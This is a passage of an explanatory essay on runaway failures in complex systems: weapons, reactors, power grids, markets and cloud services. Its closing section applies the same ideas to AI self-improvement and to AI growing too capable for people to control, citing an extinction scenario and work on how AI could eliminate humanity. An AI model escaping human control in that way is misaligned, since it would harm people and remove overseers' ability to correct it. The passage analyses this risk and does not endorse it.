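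The evidence is stronger where people knew about the fault beforehand. Exercises before the 2003 Iraq war had shown that the Patriot air defence system identified friendly aircraft poorly. During the war, three of its twelve engagements involved friendly aircraft. The Patriot shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18C, killing three people, and locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. Only the F/A-18C case fits Perrow's theory well, because several radars working close together had produced false missile tracks.

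An earlier Patriot failure, at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia in 1991, is the clearest case. A timing error grew the longer the computer ran without a restart, until the system failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect anyone to run the computer for as long as the army was running it.

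These cases show that earlier contact between users and developers could have prevented some accidents, but not that Perrow and the high reliability researchers were wrong about the rest. Perrow puts design first in his list of things that can go wrong, so his theory already covers decisions made before a system enters service. The waterfall model was also standard in American defence procurement, so it would have been used for successful systems as well as failed ones. The study's one contrasting case is software that the US Air Force developed with repeated feedback from users and then used in the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. Planning an airlift is so different from identifying a target in one minute that this case is weak evidence about weapons. A better study would compare accident rates for similar weapons whose software was developed in different ways.

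### Two barriers with a shared cause

The usual way to make a dangerous system safer is to add a barrier. If two barriers each fail one time in 100 when needed, and their failures are independent, both will fail together one time in 10,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a power cut or a mistake in the manual that a technician follows for both. The shared cause then occurs with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The remaining failures are independent and coincide with probability 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081. The total probability that both barriers fail is 0.001081, or about one in 900. This is about eleven times the probability in the first calculation, and the shared cause accounts for nearly all of it.

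Further barriers hardly help if the same cause disables them too:

| Barriers | All failures independent | A tenth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Two | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| Three | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 |

Reducing the shared part from a tenth to a hundredth would lower the chance that both barriers fail to about one in 5,000. That is a much bigger gain than a third barrier brings, so making the two barriers more different is usually better than adding another of the same kind.

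*Challenger*'s booster joints each had two rubber rings, and Leveson and colleagues write that the failure of the first led to the failure of the second, which had looked like an independent barrier. They add that confidence in the spare ring helped persuade managers to launch in the cold.

### When a safeguard adds danger

Sagan raised three further objections to redundancy. Extra parts make a system more complex, people work less carefully when they know somebody else is checking, and managers use an apparent gain in safety to run the system harder.

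The second objection, which Sagan calls shirking, can cancel all of the benefit. If an inspector working alone misses one fault in ten, but two inspectors who rely on each other each miss one in three, the pair together miss one in nine, which is worse than the lone inspector. Riskier operation has a similar effect. If a new alarm halves the chance that an emergency becomes an accident, but managers respond by running the plant so hard that emergencies become three times as common, accidents rise by 50%.

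The standard example of added complexity is Fermi 1, a reactor near Detroit that used liquid sodium as its coolant. Late in construction, engineers fitted zirconium plates at the bottom of the reactor vessel to limit the damage if fuel ever melted. In October 1966 one of the plates came loose, and the flowing sodium carried it against the inlets through which coolant reached the fuel. Some of the fuel overheated and melted, but nobody was hurt.

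A barrier that adds little protection is worth having only if it causes very little trouble. In the table above, the third barrier prevents an accident about once in every 12,500 times that people need it. If they need it once a year, it does more harm than good if it causes more than one accident every 12,500 years. With the same yearly need, a first barrier in the same plant prevents 99 accidents every hundred years, so it could cause one every few years and still be well worth having.

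Fermi 1 therefore shows that a safeguard can cause an accident, but not that safeguards usually do more harm than good. Investigators study the accidents that safeguards cause, but when a valve opens on time, operators may only note it in a logbook. The sealed building at Three Mile Island, which was clearly an extra barrier, kept in nearly all the radioactivity that the melted core released.

### Simpler ways to be safe

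Leveson and colleagues share Perrow's doubts about redundancy but not his pessimism. They count redundancy and added protection systems among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. Engineers can instead replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, separate parts that affect each other, or give two plugs different shapes so that nobody can connect the wrong wires. Such plugs need no power and no decision from anyone, and they still prevent the mistake when people stop paying attention.

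Redundancy helps against random breakdowns and slips, such as a wrong setting of a carrier's arresting gear, but not against a mistake in the design. NASA lost the *Mars Polar Lander* because its software apparently registered the jolt of the legs unfolding as a landing and shut down the engines in mid-air. A second computer running the same program would have shut them down too.

Safeguards that work on different principles are less likely to fail from the same cause. A reactor might have both rods that drop under their own weight and a separate tank of neutron-absorbing liquid, so that a bent channel could stop a rod without affecting the liquid. Passive safeguards, which work by gravity or heat without a signal or a power supply, also have fewer ways to fail. The plates in Fermi 1 were passive and had no moving parts, but they caused trouble because they could come loose where the coolant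 would carry them to the fuel. Designers therefore need to consider what any added part, even a piece of metal, will do if it breaks.

The safest interventions move a system to a state that is safe whatever else is happening, but many systems have no such state. Leveson and colleagues use this to explain why the Navy can let the lowest-ranking sailor stop a landing. An aircraft carrier usually has little traffic around it, so a jet that flies past and tries again endangers nobody. At busy airports, pilots who broke off a landing have come dangerously close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. More training would not let pilots see all the traffic, so airports have to remove the conflict by changing the landing and take-off procedures or building runways that do not cross.

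## Runaway failures in power grids, markets and cloud services

A pilot can usually break off a landing and try again, but operators can't pause a power grid while they decide what to do. Markets and cloud services can be paused, though this disrupts their users. None of these systems depends on a nuclear chain reaction, so they are a good test of whether speed, narrow margins, self-amplification and complications also combine when nuclear physics doesn't force them to. They can also show whether loosening one of these features is enough to stop a runaway failure.

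### How one fault overloads the rest

Suppose three parallel lines supply a city, and each can carry 100 megawatts (MW). If each carries 60 MW and one trips, meaning that a protective switch disconnects it, the other two carry 90 MW each and the city keeps its power. If each carries 70 MW, only a sixth more, the same fault causes a blackout. The other two lines have to carry 105 MW each, so one overheats and trips, and the last line trips when it has to carry all 210 MW.

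All the generators on an alternating-current grid turn in step. When a power station stops, the remaining generators have to carry its load and begin to slow down, which lowers the grid's frequency. If they slow too much, their protective equipment disconnects them, leaving even fewer to carry the load. To prevent this, automatic relays cut off blocks of customers when the frequency falls too far, which engineers call load shedding.

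The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 spread as failing power lines overloaded others. Alarm software had failed in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, so its operators did not know that, over about 36 minutes, three major lines had sagged into trees and tripped. The power shifted to smaller lines, which tripped too. Shortly before 4:06 p.m. another major line disconnected, and within about seven minutes some 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power. The official investigators thought that cutting off about 1,500 MW of customers around Cleveland and Akron beforehand might have prevented the blackout. The operators had time to do this but, much like the crew at Three Mile Island, did not know they needed to act.

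### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The Iberian blackout began with voltage that was too high. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) calls it the most severe blackout in Europe in over 20 years and the first ever to result from overvoltage.

Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between electric and magnetic fields without doing useful work. As Bialek (2026) explains in *Iberian blackout*, equipment that produces reactive power raises the voltage, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. A transmission line produces a nearly constant amount but absorbs an amount that grows with the square of the current, so a lightly loaded line produces more than it absorbs and pushes the voltage up.

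Conventional power stations can adjust how much reactive power they absorb, and grid operators can connect shunt reactors, large coils that also absorb it. But most large Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. When their output fell, they absorbed less and the voltage rose.

Two episodes of oscillation, in which power swung back and forth across the grid, preceded the collapse. Operators calmed them by reconnecting lines inside Spain and reducing exports to France. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) counts 11 reconnected lines, and Bialek counts ten. Both measures worked, but they also spread less current over more lines, which raised the voltage. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives the sequence that followed:

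| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | First oscillation, which the panel traced to converters in southern Spain |
| 12:19–12:22 | Second oscillation, a slower one involving much of the continent |
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW, and the voltage climbs |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, a loss of 727 MW |
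| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnects in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding starts |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

According to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*, the panel's coordinator put the point of no return at 12:33:18, 21 seconds after the first large trip. The second trip came 19 seconds after the first, and the third about a second later.

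The feedback is easiest to see at Granada. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, note that the plants behind the transformer had been absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power when it tripped. Losing that absorption along with the 355 MW raised the voltage at other plants towards the level at which their own protection would disconnect them, and every further trip had the same effect. They estimate that the earlier 500 MW cut in output had removed only about 100 megavars of absorption.

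Spain's rules left very little margin between the highest voltage allowed on the grid and the voltage at which generators could disconnect. Most of Europe runs its 400-kilovolt lines between 380 and 420 kilovolts, but Spain allowed up to 435, and some generators only had to stay connected up to 435. The margin was even smaller in practice. The line at Granada was at 417.9 kilovolts, within even the stricter European range, when the transformer tripped. The protective relay measured the voltage on the other side of the transformer, where it could be too high while the operators' screens looked normal. Some plants also had relays set to disconnect at a lower voltage than the rules allowed.

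At 12:32 operators had connected only about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity. They had disconnected some reactors when the voltage dipped during the oscillations, and had to reconnect them by hand. Albustami and Taha cite the panel's finding that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds.

Automatic load shedding started as designed but failed to stop the collapse. It is meant to correct a shortage of generation, and by then there was one, but high voltage had caused it. Bialek argues that cutting off customers raised the voltage further, because their equipment had been absorbing reactive power and the lines now carried even less current. If he is right, a measure that might have prevented the 2003 collapse in Ohio worsened the one in Spain. The panel confirmed that load shedding could not stop an overvoltage cascade, but its briefing does not include Bialek's claim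 that it made the voltage worse.

### Loosening one feature at a time

The panel's simulations of the blackout showed that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented it, but that more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal in step with Europe. Inertia, the resistance of heavy spinning machines to changes in speed, slows changes in frequency and gives people and controls longer to respond. But the cascade of trips was removing the forces that hold the generators in step, so a grid with more inertia would have fallen out of step too.

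Albustami and Taha went further and changed one feature at a time in computer models of grids. They took the event that threatened the largest cascade in each model and counted how many further plants tripped within one second:

| Change | Standard 39-bus grid | North-eastern American grid | British grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 4 | 17 |
| Something replaces the reactive absorption of each tripped plant | 3 | 1 | 2 |
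| Plants adjust reactive power to the voltage | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Relays wait 0.2 seconds before tripping | Little change | Little change | 6 |

The first two changes weaken the feedback, and both shrank the cascade in every grid. The relay delay only slows the cascade, and it clearly helped in one of the three grids. Disconnecting customers started the cascade in the first two grids, which makes Bialek's point about load shedding more plausible.

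Faster control does not always help either. In the 39-bus grid, the voltage at one plant exceeded its limit within 5 milliseconds, but the fastest available device took 20 milliseconds to start. In the British model, absorbing an extra 67 megavars of reactive power prevented all 17 trips in the first second, but the voltage kept rising and 12 plants tripped later. Preventing those later trips as well required up to twice as much absorption.

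Albustami and Taha checked these simulations against other simulations of the same models. They deliberately started the plants close to their limits, so the results do not show how often a real grid is in such a state. A fourth model never produced a cascade, whatever they changed.

Portugal's grid provides a rough real-world comparison. Bialek says that Portugal's renewable plants had to help control the voltage, and that the country had no voltage problem until the failure of Spain's grid brought down its own. Portugal also kept to the 420-kilovolt limit, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of weaker feedback from that of a wider margin.

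The panel's recommendations address most of the features. Renewable plants should control voltage instead of following a fixed ratio, operators should automate the shunt reactors, Spain should keep to the European voltage range, and owners should check that their relays do not trip too early. The panel also wants defence plans that detect a fast rise in voltage. All of this is voluntary, and some of it costs money. The inverter that connects a solar plant to the grid may have to give up some sellable power to handle more reactive power. Relays that wait longer leave expensive equipment exposed to high voltage for longer.

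Albustami and Taha think nobody could have predicted the blackout's minute-by-minute path, but that the weaknesses were visible beforehand. Power Magazine adds that the panel found similar root causes in a 2024 incident in south-eastern Europe. These findings could support both Perrow and his critics. The interaction between damping oscillations and raising the voltage fits Perrow's idea of a system accident. But somebody could have dealt with the manual reactors and badly set relays without predicting that interaction, just as Soviet engineers could have fixed the RBMK's control rods without foreseeing the test at Chernobyl.

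### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010 American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and mostly recovered within half an hour. The regulators of futures (the CFTC) and shares (the SEC) jointly conducted the official investigation, which is listed in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

The trouble started in the E-Mini, a contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. At 2:32 p.m., on a day when investors were already nervous about Greek debt, a fund manager began selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The fund's algorithm aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

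High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts, but they don't like to hold contracts for long, so they sold them to one another. In one stretch of about 15 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts, yet their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The algorithm treated all this trading as a sign of a busy market in which it could safely sell faster.

Suppose the algorithm sells 1,000 contracts in one minute and each changes hands twelve times, adding 12,000 to the volume. The algorithm then sells 9 per cent of that, or 1,080 contracts, in the next minute, and the loop grows. If each contract changes hands only ten times, the algorithm sells 900 and the loop dies out, so the same algorithm can be harmless on a quiet day. The regulators did not measure how much one minute's sales increased the next minute's, and the size of the fund's total order limited how far this loop could go.

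In the flash crash, the margin was the supply of willing buyers. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that between 2:32 and 2:45 investors with a lasting reason to sell sold about 80,000 contracts, while those with a lasting reason to buy bought about 50,000. That left about 30,000 with firms that wanted to resell them. From 2:41 the price fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes.

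At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's Stop Logic safeguard paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. It acts when waiting orders to sell at lower prices would trigger one another and push the price down too far. When trading resumed, more buyers came in and the price began to recover. The fund's algorithm kept selling until 2:51, while the price was rising.

The five-second pause did not have to remove the original seller to stop the fall. Five seconds gives a person little time to react, but it was long enough for firms' computers to cancel old orders and post new ones at prices the firms could accept. The timing strongly suggests that the pause ended the fall, but with only one crash to study, nobody can know whether buyers were about to return anyway.

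The trouble in individual shares continued. Many trading firms' systems had paused automatically because prices were moving unusually, and for some shares the only buy orders left were stub quotes, very low bids that dealers post only because the rules require them to quote a price. Some shares briefly traded at a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices over 60 per cent away from those before the crash.

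The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in a share when its price moved too quickly, but the other exchanges did not. Euromoney's *FX comment* reports the regulators' early hypothesis that this difference made matters worse. Sellers who could not trade in New York could send their orders to exchanges with fewer buyers. Regulators then introduced pauses for single shares across all American exchanges. At first, trading in a share stopped for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes.

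The official account has been challenged. Drum (2010) quoted the *New York Times* as saying that the investigators had found no market manipulation. In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house near London, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the next year. His orders may have helped scare off buyers, but how much they mattered is disputed. The case bears more on who started the fall than on how the fall amplified itself.

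### Knight Capital, or speed without a loop

Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. According to a 2013 SEC order, a technician had installed new software on seven of Knight's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new software reused a switch that had once activated a routine called Power Peg, which was still on the eighth server. When the market opened, customers' orders triggered the routine.

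Power Peg was supposed to stop once it had filled an order, but years earlier Knight had moved the code that counted the filled shares, so the routine kept sending orders. It produced more than four million trades from 212 customer orders. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those run Power Peg as well.

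Knight's failure was fast and had a serious complication, but its trades did not make other firms' computers produce more of the same. The routine lacked negative feedback because the count that should have stopped it was missing. Knight lost an average of roughly $10 million a minute, so responding after 22 minutes instead of 45 might have saved about half the money. If the losses had doubled every few minutes, the same faster response would have saved nearly all of it. The losses nearly destroyed the firm, but the market as a whole kept working.

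### Failures that outlast their cause

A cloud service can stay down after engineers have fixed the problem that brought it down. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) calls this a metastable failure. A trigger, such as a short loss of capacity, pushes the system into a bad state, and a feedback loop keeps it there.

A service might be able to handle 1,000 requests a second and normally get 700. If a request fails, the customer's software retries it up to three times. If a brief fault makes every request fail, each of the 700 new requests a second leads to four attempts. The service then receives 2,800 requests a second, nearly three times what it can handle, and stays overloaded after the fault ends.

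Overload alone doesn't quite explain this, because only 700 new requests arrive each second, and the service would soon catch up if it answered 1,000 of those 2,800 attempts in time. It can't catch up when requests spend so long in the queue that the customers' software has stopped waiting by the time an answer comes. The service then uses all its capacity on abandoned requests, so all 700 new ones count as failures and are retried.

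| Retries allowed | Load while everything fails | Result once the fault has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Three per request | 2,800 a second | Stays down |
| One per request | 1,400 a second | Stays down |
| At most a tenth of new requests | 770 a second | Recovers |
| None | 700 a second | Recovers |

With three retries, each new request can cause four attempts, so a service that can handle 1,000 attempts a second can recover unaided only if fewer than 250 new requests arrive each second. At 700 it looks healthy, with 30 per cent of its capacity to spare, but a short fault can bring it down until engineers intervene. They could restore it by admitting only 200 new requests a second. Even if all of those failed at first, they would cause only 800 attempts a second, so the queue would shrink, answers would arrive in time again, and the retries would stop. The engineers could then gradually let everyone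 back in. Alternatively, the service could reject surplus requests immediately and use its capacity for requests whose senders were still waiting.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) examines 22 such failures, found by searching public incident reports, at organisations ranging from small companies to the largest cloud providers. The search shows that the problem is widespread, but not what share of outages it causes. The engineer Marc Brooker (2021) praised Bronson and colleagues' idea but thought they had overstated how new it was, because people in control engineering, health care and operations research had long known of similar failures. He also thought their comments on organisations echoed Rasmussen.

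Engineers can find some of these weaknesses in advance. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues used mathematical models and simulations in *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025) to work out when a simple service would be vulnerable. Finding a feedback loop nobody has thought of is harder, and in 2021 Bronson and colleagues described protection against unknown metastable failures as an open problem.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

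Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computers, databases and other services to companies. Its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an outage in the Northern Virginia region that lasted from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025 until the next afternoon.

The failure began with the DNS records for a database called DynamoDB. DNS translates names into the numerical addresses that computers use. One AWS program regularly wrote new plans for these records, and three copies of another program applied them. The copies ran independently in separate locations so that the system would keep working if one failed.

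That night one copy was unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it reached the main DynamoDB record, a second copy had installed a much newer plan. The slow copy overwrote that plan with its own older one, which the second copy then deleted while clearing out old plans. The deletion left the record empty and in a state that none of the copies could repair, which took down the service the redundant copies were meant to keep running.

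Engineers restored the DNS records by hand at 2:25 a.m., but much of the trouble continued. Another AWS system, which manages the physical servers that customers rent, relied on DynamoDB to renew its leases, and many had expired during the outage. A lease is a temporary record that a manager is in charge of a server, and AWS cannot start a new virtual machine on a server without one.

The managers now tried to renew all of them at once. There were so many that the attempts timed out before finishing, and each timeout put more work in the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". Its engineers had no established procedure for it and tried several remedies. At 4:14 a.m. they began limiting incoming work and restarting some of the managers, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 a.m. every server had a lease again.

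The recovery caused further trouble. New machines came into service before their network settings had reached them, so automatic health checks failed on equipment that was fine. The checks repeatedly took this equipment out of service and put it back when the next check succeeded. This switching overloaded the checking system and set off an automatic failover, which removed still more working capacity. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned the failover off, and the connection errors stopped. AWS did not fully restore virtual machine rentals until 1:50 p.m., more than eleven hours after the original fault had ended.

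This collapse closely fits the definition of a metastable failure, and it was slow enough for people to respond. The engineers had hours, but they had no known way to restore the system and had to proceed carefully to avoid making things worse.

### What the brakes do and what they cost

The cases have different mixtures of the four features:

| Case | Speed | Margin | Feedback | Complication | What stopped it |
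|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America, 2003 | An hour of warning, then minutes | Other lines near their limits | Tripped lines overload the rest | Failed alarms | The grid broke into islands, some of which kept supply and demand in balance |
| Iberia, 2025 | 21 seconds from first large trip to point of no return | Little or none between permitted and disconnection voltage | Tripped plants stop absorbing reactive power | Calming the oscillations raised the voltage | Nothing inside Iberia; the links to its neighbours disconnected |
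| Flash Crash, 2010 | Minutes | Few willing buyers | Selling raises volume and drives off buyers | The algorithm took volume for demand | A five-second pause, in the futures market |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | 45 minutes | The firm's own money | None across the market | Old code on one server | Staff shut the system off |
| AWS, 2025 | Hours | Time allowed for each lease | Timed-out work returns to the queue | Redundant programs interfered with each other | Engineers limited the work and restarted managers |

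Retry limits reduce feedback by lowering the number of new attempts that each failure causes, which is analogous to the multiplication factor in a reactor. However, some requests then fail that would have succeeded on a second or third try. This drawback is small for a service that is usually healthy, and it is smaller with a cap on total retries than with a ban, because the cap hardly affects customers until many requests fail together.

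Load shedding widens the margin by reducing the load on whatever is still working, but the people it disconnects lose service. In the invented cloud service, engineers would turn away 500 of every 700 requests for a short time instead of failing all 700 indefinitely, which is an easy choice if they know that the service is stuck. A utility manager in 2003 would have had to black out part of Cleveland to prevent a disaster that his screens did not show. If this had worked, customers might have complained about an unnecessary blackout.

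A trading pause gives people time to respond and interrupts the feedback, because no falling price can trigger another sale while nobody is trading. But it also prevents people from selling when they may badly need to. The length is hard to choose. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought five seconds had worked well in May 2010 but might be too short after major news. A longer pause can itself cause selling. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and for the rest of the day after 7 per cent. Prices hit both limits on two of the first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of the opening. The regulators suspended the rule that evening. Many observers thought that investors had rushed to sell before trading stopped.

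Extra time helps only if something useful happens during it. In the E-Mini market, buyers were ready to come back. In Spain, the remaining shunt reactors needed more than a few extra seconds, and more inertia would not have provided what the grid lacked. The AWS engineers had plenty of time, but the collapse continued until they reduced the load.

A safeguard can also respond to the wrong quantity. Spanish load shedding responded to falling frequency when the underlying problem was high voltage. The protective relays disconnected individual transformers and solar plants, which saved them from damage but spread the failure. At AWS, the failover took working equipment out of service.

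AWS has since decided to limit how much capacity a single load balancer, which spreads traffic across machines, can remove when health checks fail. The limit will sometimes keep broken machines in service longer, but it will also give engineers a chance to notice when machines that failed the checks are still working.

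## Whether AI development can run away like a chain reaction

Runaway failures in grids, markets and cloud services take minutes or hours. Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same four features to the years-long attempt to build AI smarter than people. Their book's online *Resources for Chapter 10* describe the task as getting useful work from such an AI "reliably and without causing a catastrophe".

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that AI development combines all four factors. The speed comes from computers, which work far faster than the people supervising them. The book predicts a narrow margin between an AI that is too weak to be very useful and one that is too capable to control. Self-amplification comes from AI that helps to build better AI. The complications come from the inside of the models, which nobody understands, because developers train an AI on huge amounts of data instead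 of writing its behaviour line by line. The book's website adds that people are "very, very far" from modelling AI even a fraction as well as Fermi understood chain reactions.

Soares's argument that AI is dangerous does not depend on a runaway, however. In *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast, the host asked him how central self-improving AI was to his thesis, and he answered "not central at all". He called it plausible, but less so for today's models, which are so tangled that an AI may understand its own workings no better than people do. According to a review of the book on LessWrong, a discussion forum, AI research in the book's own extinction story speeds up sharply only after humans have lost control.

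### When AI helps to build AI

Yudkowsky's earlier report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* quoted a researcher's 2010 complaint about a "notable lack of models" of how AI might rapidly improve itself. Economists have since built several, and the central arithmetic is the same as for a heap of uranium, with r in place of k. If each unit of progress in AI helps researchers make r further units, and r is below 1, each initial unit leads to a total of 1/(1 − r) units. When r is 0.5, the help from AI doubles the progress that researchers would have made without it. When r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit for as long as r stays at or above 1.

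AI can improve AI without causing an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for all possible outcomes, including a loop that only multiplies the speed of progress and one that soon dies out.

The best attempt to estimate r comes from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask when progress would keep speeding up without more researchers, chips or other outside inputs, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. They measure AI progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and with algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers reach the same capability with less computing power.

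Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling every year, so they assume that 1 per cent more effort eventually brings 1 per cent more efficiency. Raising a model's score by one point takes about 15 per cent more efficiency. A one-point improvement therefore has to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive to generate the next point unaided. They estimate from engineers' reports of their own productivity that the actual gain has been about 9 per cent per point since the launch of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test software with little supervision.

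Nine divided by fifteen is 0.6, which can stand in for r. Cunningham and colleagues do not present their result this way, but it shows what a stronger loop would do:

| Research gain per point | r | Eventual progress from one unit |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 per cent | 0.5 | 2 units |
| 9 per cent | 0.6 | 2.5 units |
| 12 per cent | 0.8 | 5 units |
| 13.5 per cent | 0.9 | 10 units |
| 15 per cent or more | 1 or more | No limit while r stays there |

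On these figures, AI development is not running away. But Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that the gain per point has been rising, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In the table, a rise from 9 to 12 per cent doubles the eventual progress, and a further 1.5 percentage points doubles it again.

They call the calibration very rough, and the threshold depends heavily on which estimates are used. The tripling of efficiency each year covers only pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. They also list an estimate for the whole process, a tenfold gain each year, which would lower the threshold from 15 per cent to about 7 and mean that the loop was already self-sustaining. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assumed, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal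 coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort is growing ninefold a year instead of threefold, the threshold rises to about 30 per cent. Nobody outside the companies has the spending figures to settle this.

### Figures from inside the companies

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public tests cannot reveal how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that the evidence must come from inside companies like Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. This is true, but it means the companies are measuring themselves. Even simple figures vary between reports. The Next Web's headline is *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, while The Decoder's is *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

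The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of the pace of research. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey in which technical workers thought AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and an Anthropic document on its Claude Mythos Preview model that reports a gain of about fourfold. The number of lines of code added per Anthropic engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Cunningham and colleagues find the size of these gains hard to interpret but the upward trend clear.

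Even if an AI does a large share of the research itself, research may not speed up by much. Suppose an AI did a quarter of a company's research instantly and people did the rest at their old pace. The work would take 75 per cent of the time it used to, so it would be only a third faster. The effect would be larger if the AI also did useful work that nobody would otherwise have done.

The effect of a feedback loop also takes time to appear. An r of 0.6 eventually multiplies progress by 2.5, but the follow-on gains arrive in rounds. The total is 1.6 times the initial gain after one round and passes 2 times only in the third. A company partway through this process could have a loop of that strength and not yet see its pace double, so its current pace might look much the same as that of a company with a weaker loop.

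### Fast models and slow research

An AI model produces text and code much faster than a person can. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast, in the *From AGI to Superintelligence* section of *Situational Awareness*, that automated researchers would work at more than ten times human speed and outnumber a leading laboratory's staff by more than 100,000 to one. He thought they could make about a decade of algorithmic progress in a year.

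Research also needs experiments, which take computing power. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only about a tenth of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of its models and the rest for experiments. Suppose a project needs ten days of thinking and programming and twenty days of running experiments. If AI makes the thinking and programming a hundred times faster, the project still takes just over twenty days, a speedup of only about 1.5 times. Faster researchers might choose better experiments or find ways to test ideas on smaller models, which would shorten the twenty days but not eliminate them.

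The Next Web reports that Claude produces so much code at Anthropic that human review has become the bottleneck. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to account for most of the total time.

Something similar can happen within the technology. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of training but not another. If two necessary steps each use half the computing power, and AI cuts the first step's use a thousandfold, the whole process still needs about half as much computing power as before. Progress then stalls until AI can improve the second step too. Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest gains where developers can easily check whether a change works, such as when making a finished model run faster. These gains need not make the model better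 at anything else, so AI could speed up part of its own development without having a similar effect on the economy.

However, capable AI brings in money that buys more chips and data, easing some of the bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues leave this loop out of their estimate, partly because they expect it to be slower.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds that the length of the development cycle limits how fast gains can grow. He defines a reproduction number for AI research as the gain in research productivity from better AI, times the fraction of that gain that survives testing and review and reaches the next system, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. When this number is above 1, gains build on each other from one cycle to the next, but they cannot grow by more than this factor in each cycle, however much computing power a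 company adds.

If the number is 1.5 and a cycle lasts six months, an extra gain takes nearly three years to grow tenfold. If a cycle lasts one month, it takes less than six months. A government that takes two years to pass a law might keep up in the first case but not the second.

The development cycle thus slows AI's growth, just as waiting for delayed neutrons slowed the chain reaction in Fermi's pile. But developers can put some improvements to use within days, without training a new model, for example by giving an existing model better tools or making it cheaper to run. The comparison suggests that if these quick improvements alone ever pushed the number above 1, the long training cycle would no longer hold back the pace. The estimates so far do not separate quick improvements from slow ones, so the averages could hide this danger.

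### A margin that nobody has measured

A uranium reactor's margin runs from k = 1 to prompt criticality at about k = 1.0065, and physicists knew about both points before they built the pile. For AI, there is a rough estimate of something like the first point but no estimate of the second.

The two points may not be on the same scale. Burtsev, like Cunningham and colleagues, asks when progress would feed itself. Yudkowsky and Soares ask when an AI would become too capable for people to control, which depends on what it can do, what access it has and what it is trying to achieve. Research could pass the first point while every model stayed manageable, and a company could build an uncontrollable model through ordinary human effort, with r well below 1.

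*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes the second problem as a gap between what AI can do and what developers, governments and technical safeguards can keep in check. The paper warns that neither side has an agreed measure and that the idea gives no universal safety threshold. The gap can widen while the safeguards are still good enough, or stay the same when they were never good enough. Nobody can therefore say that the margin for AI is narrow in the sense that 0.65 per cent is narrow. Calling it narrow is a judgement about how quickly useful abilities turn into dangerous ones.

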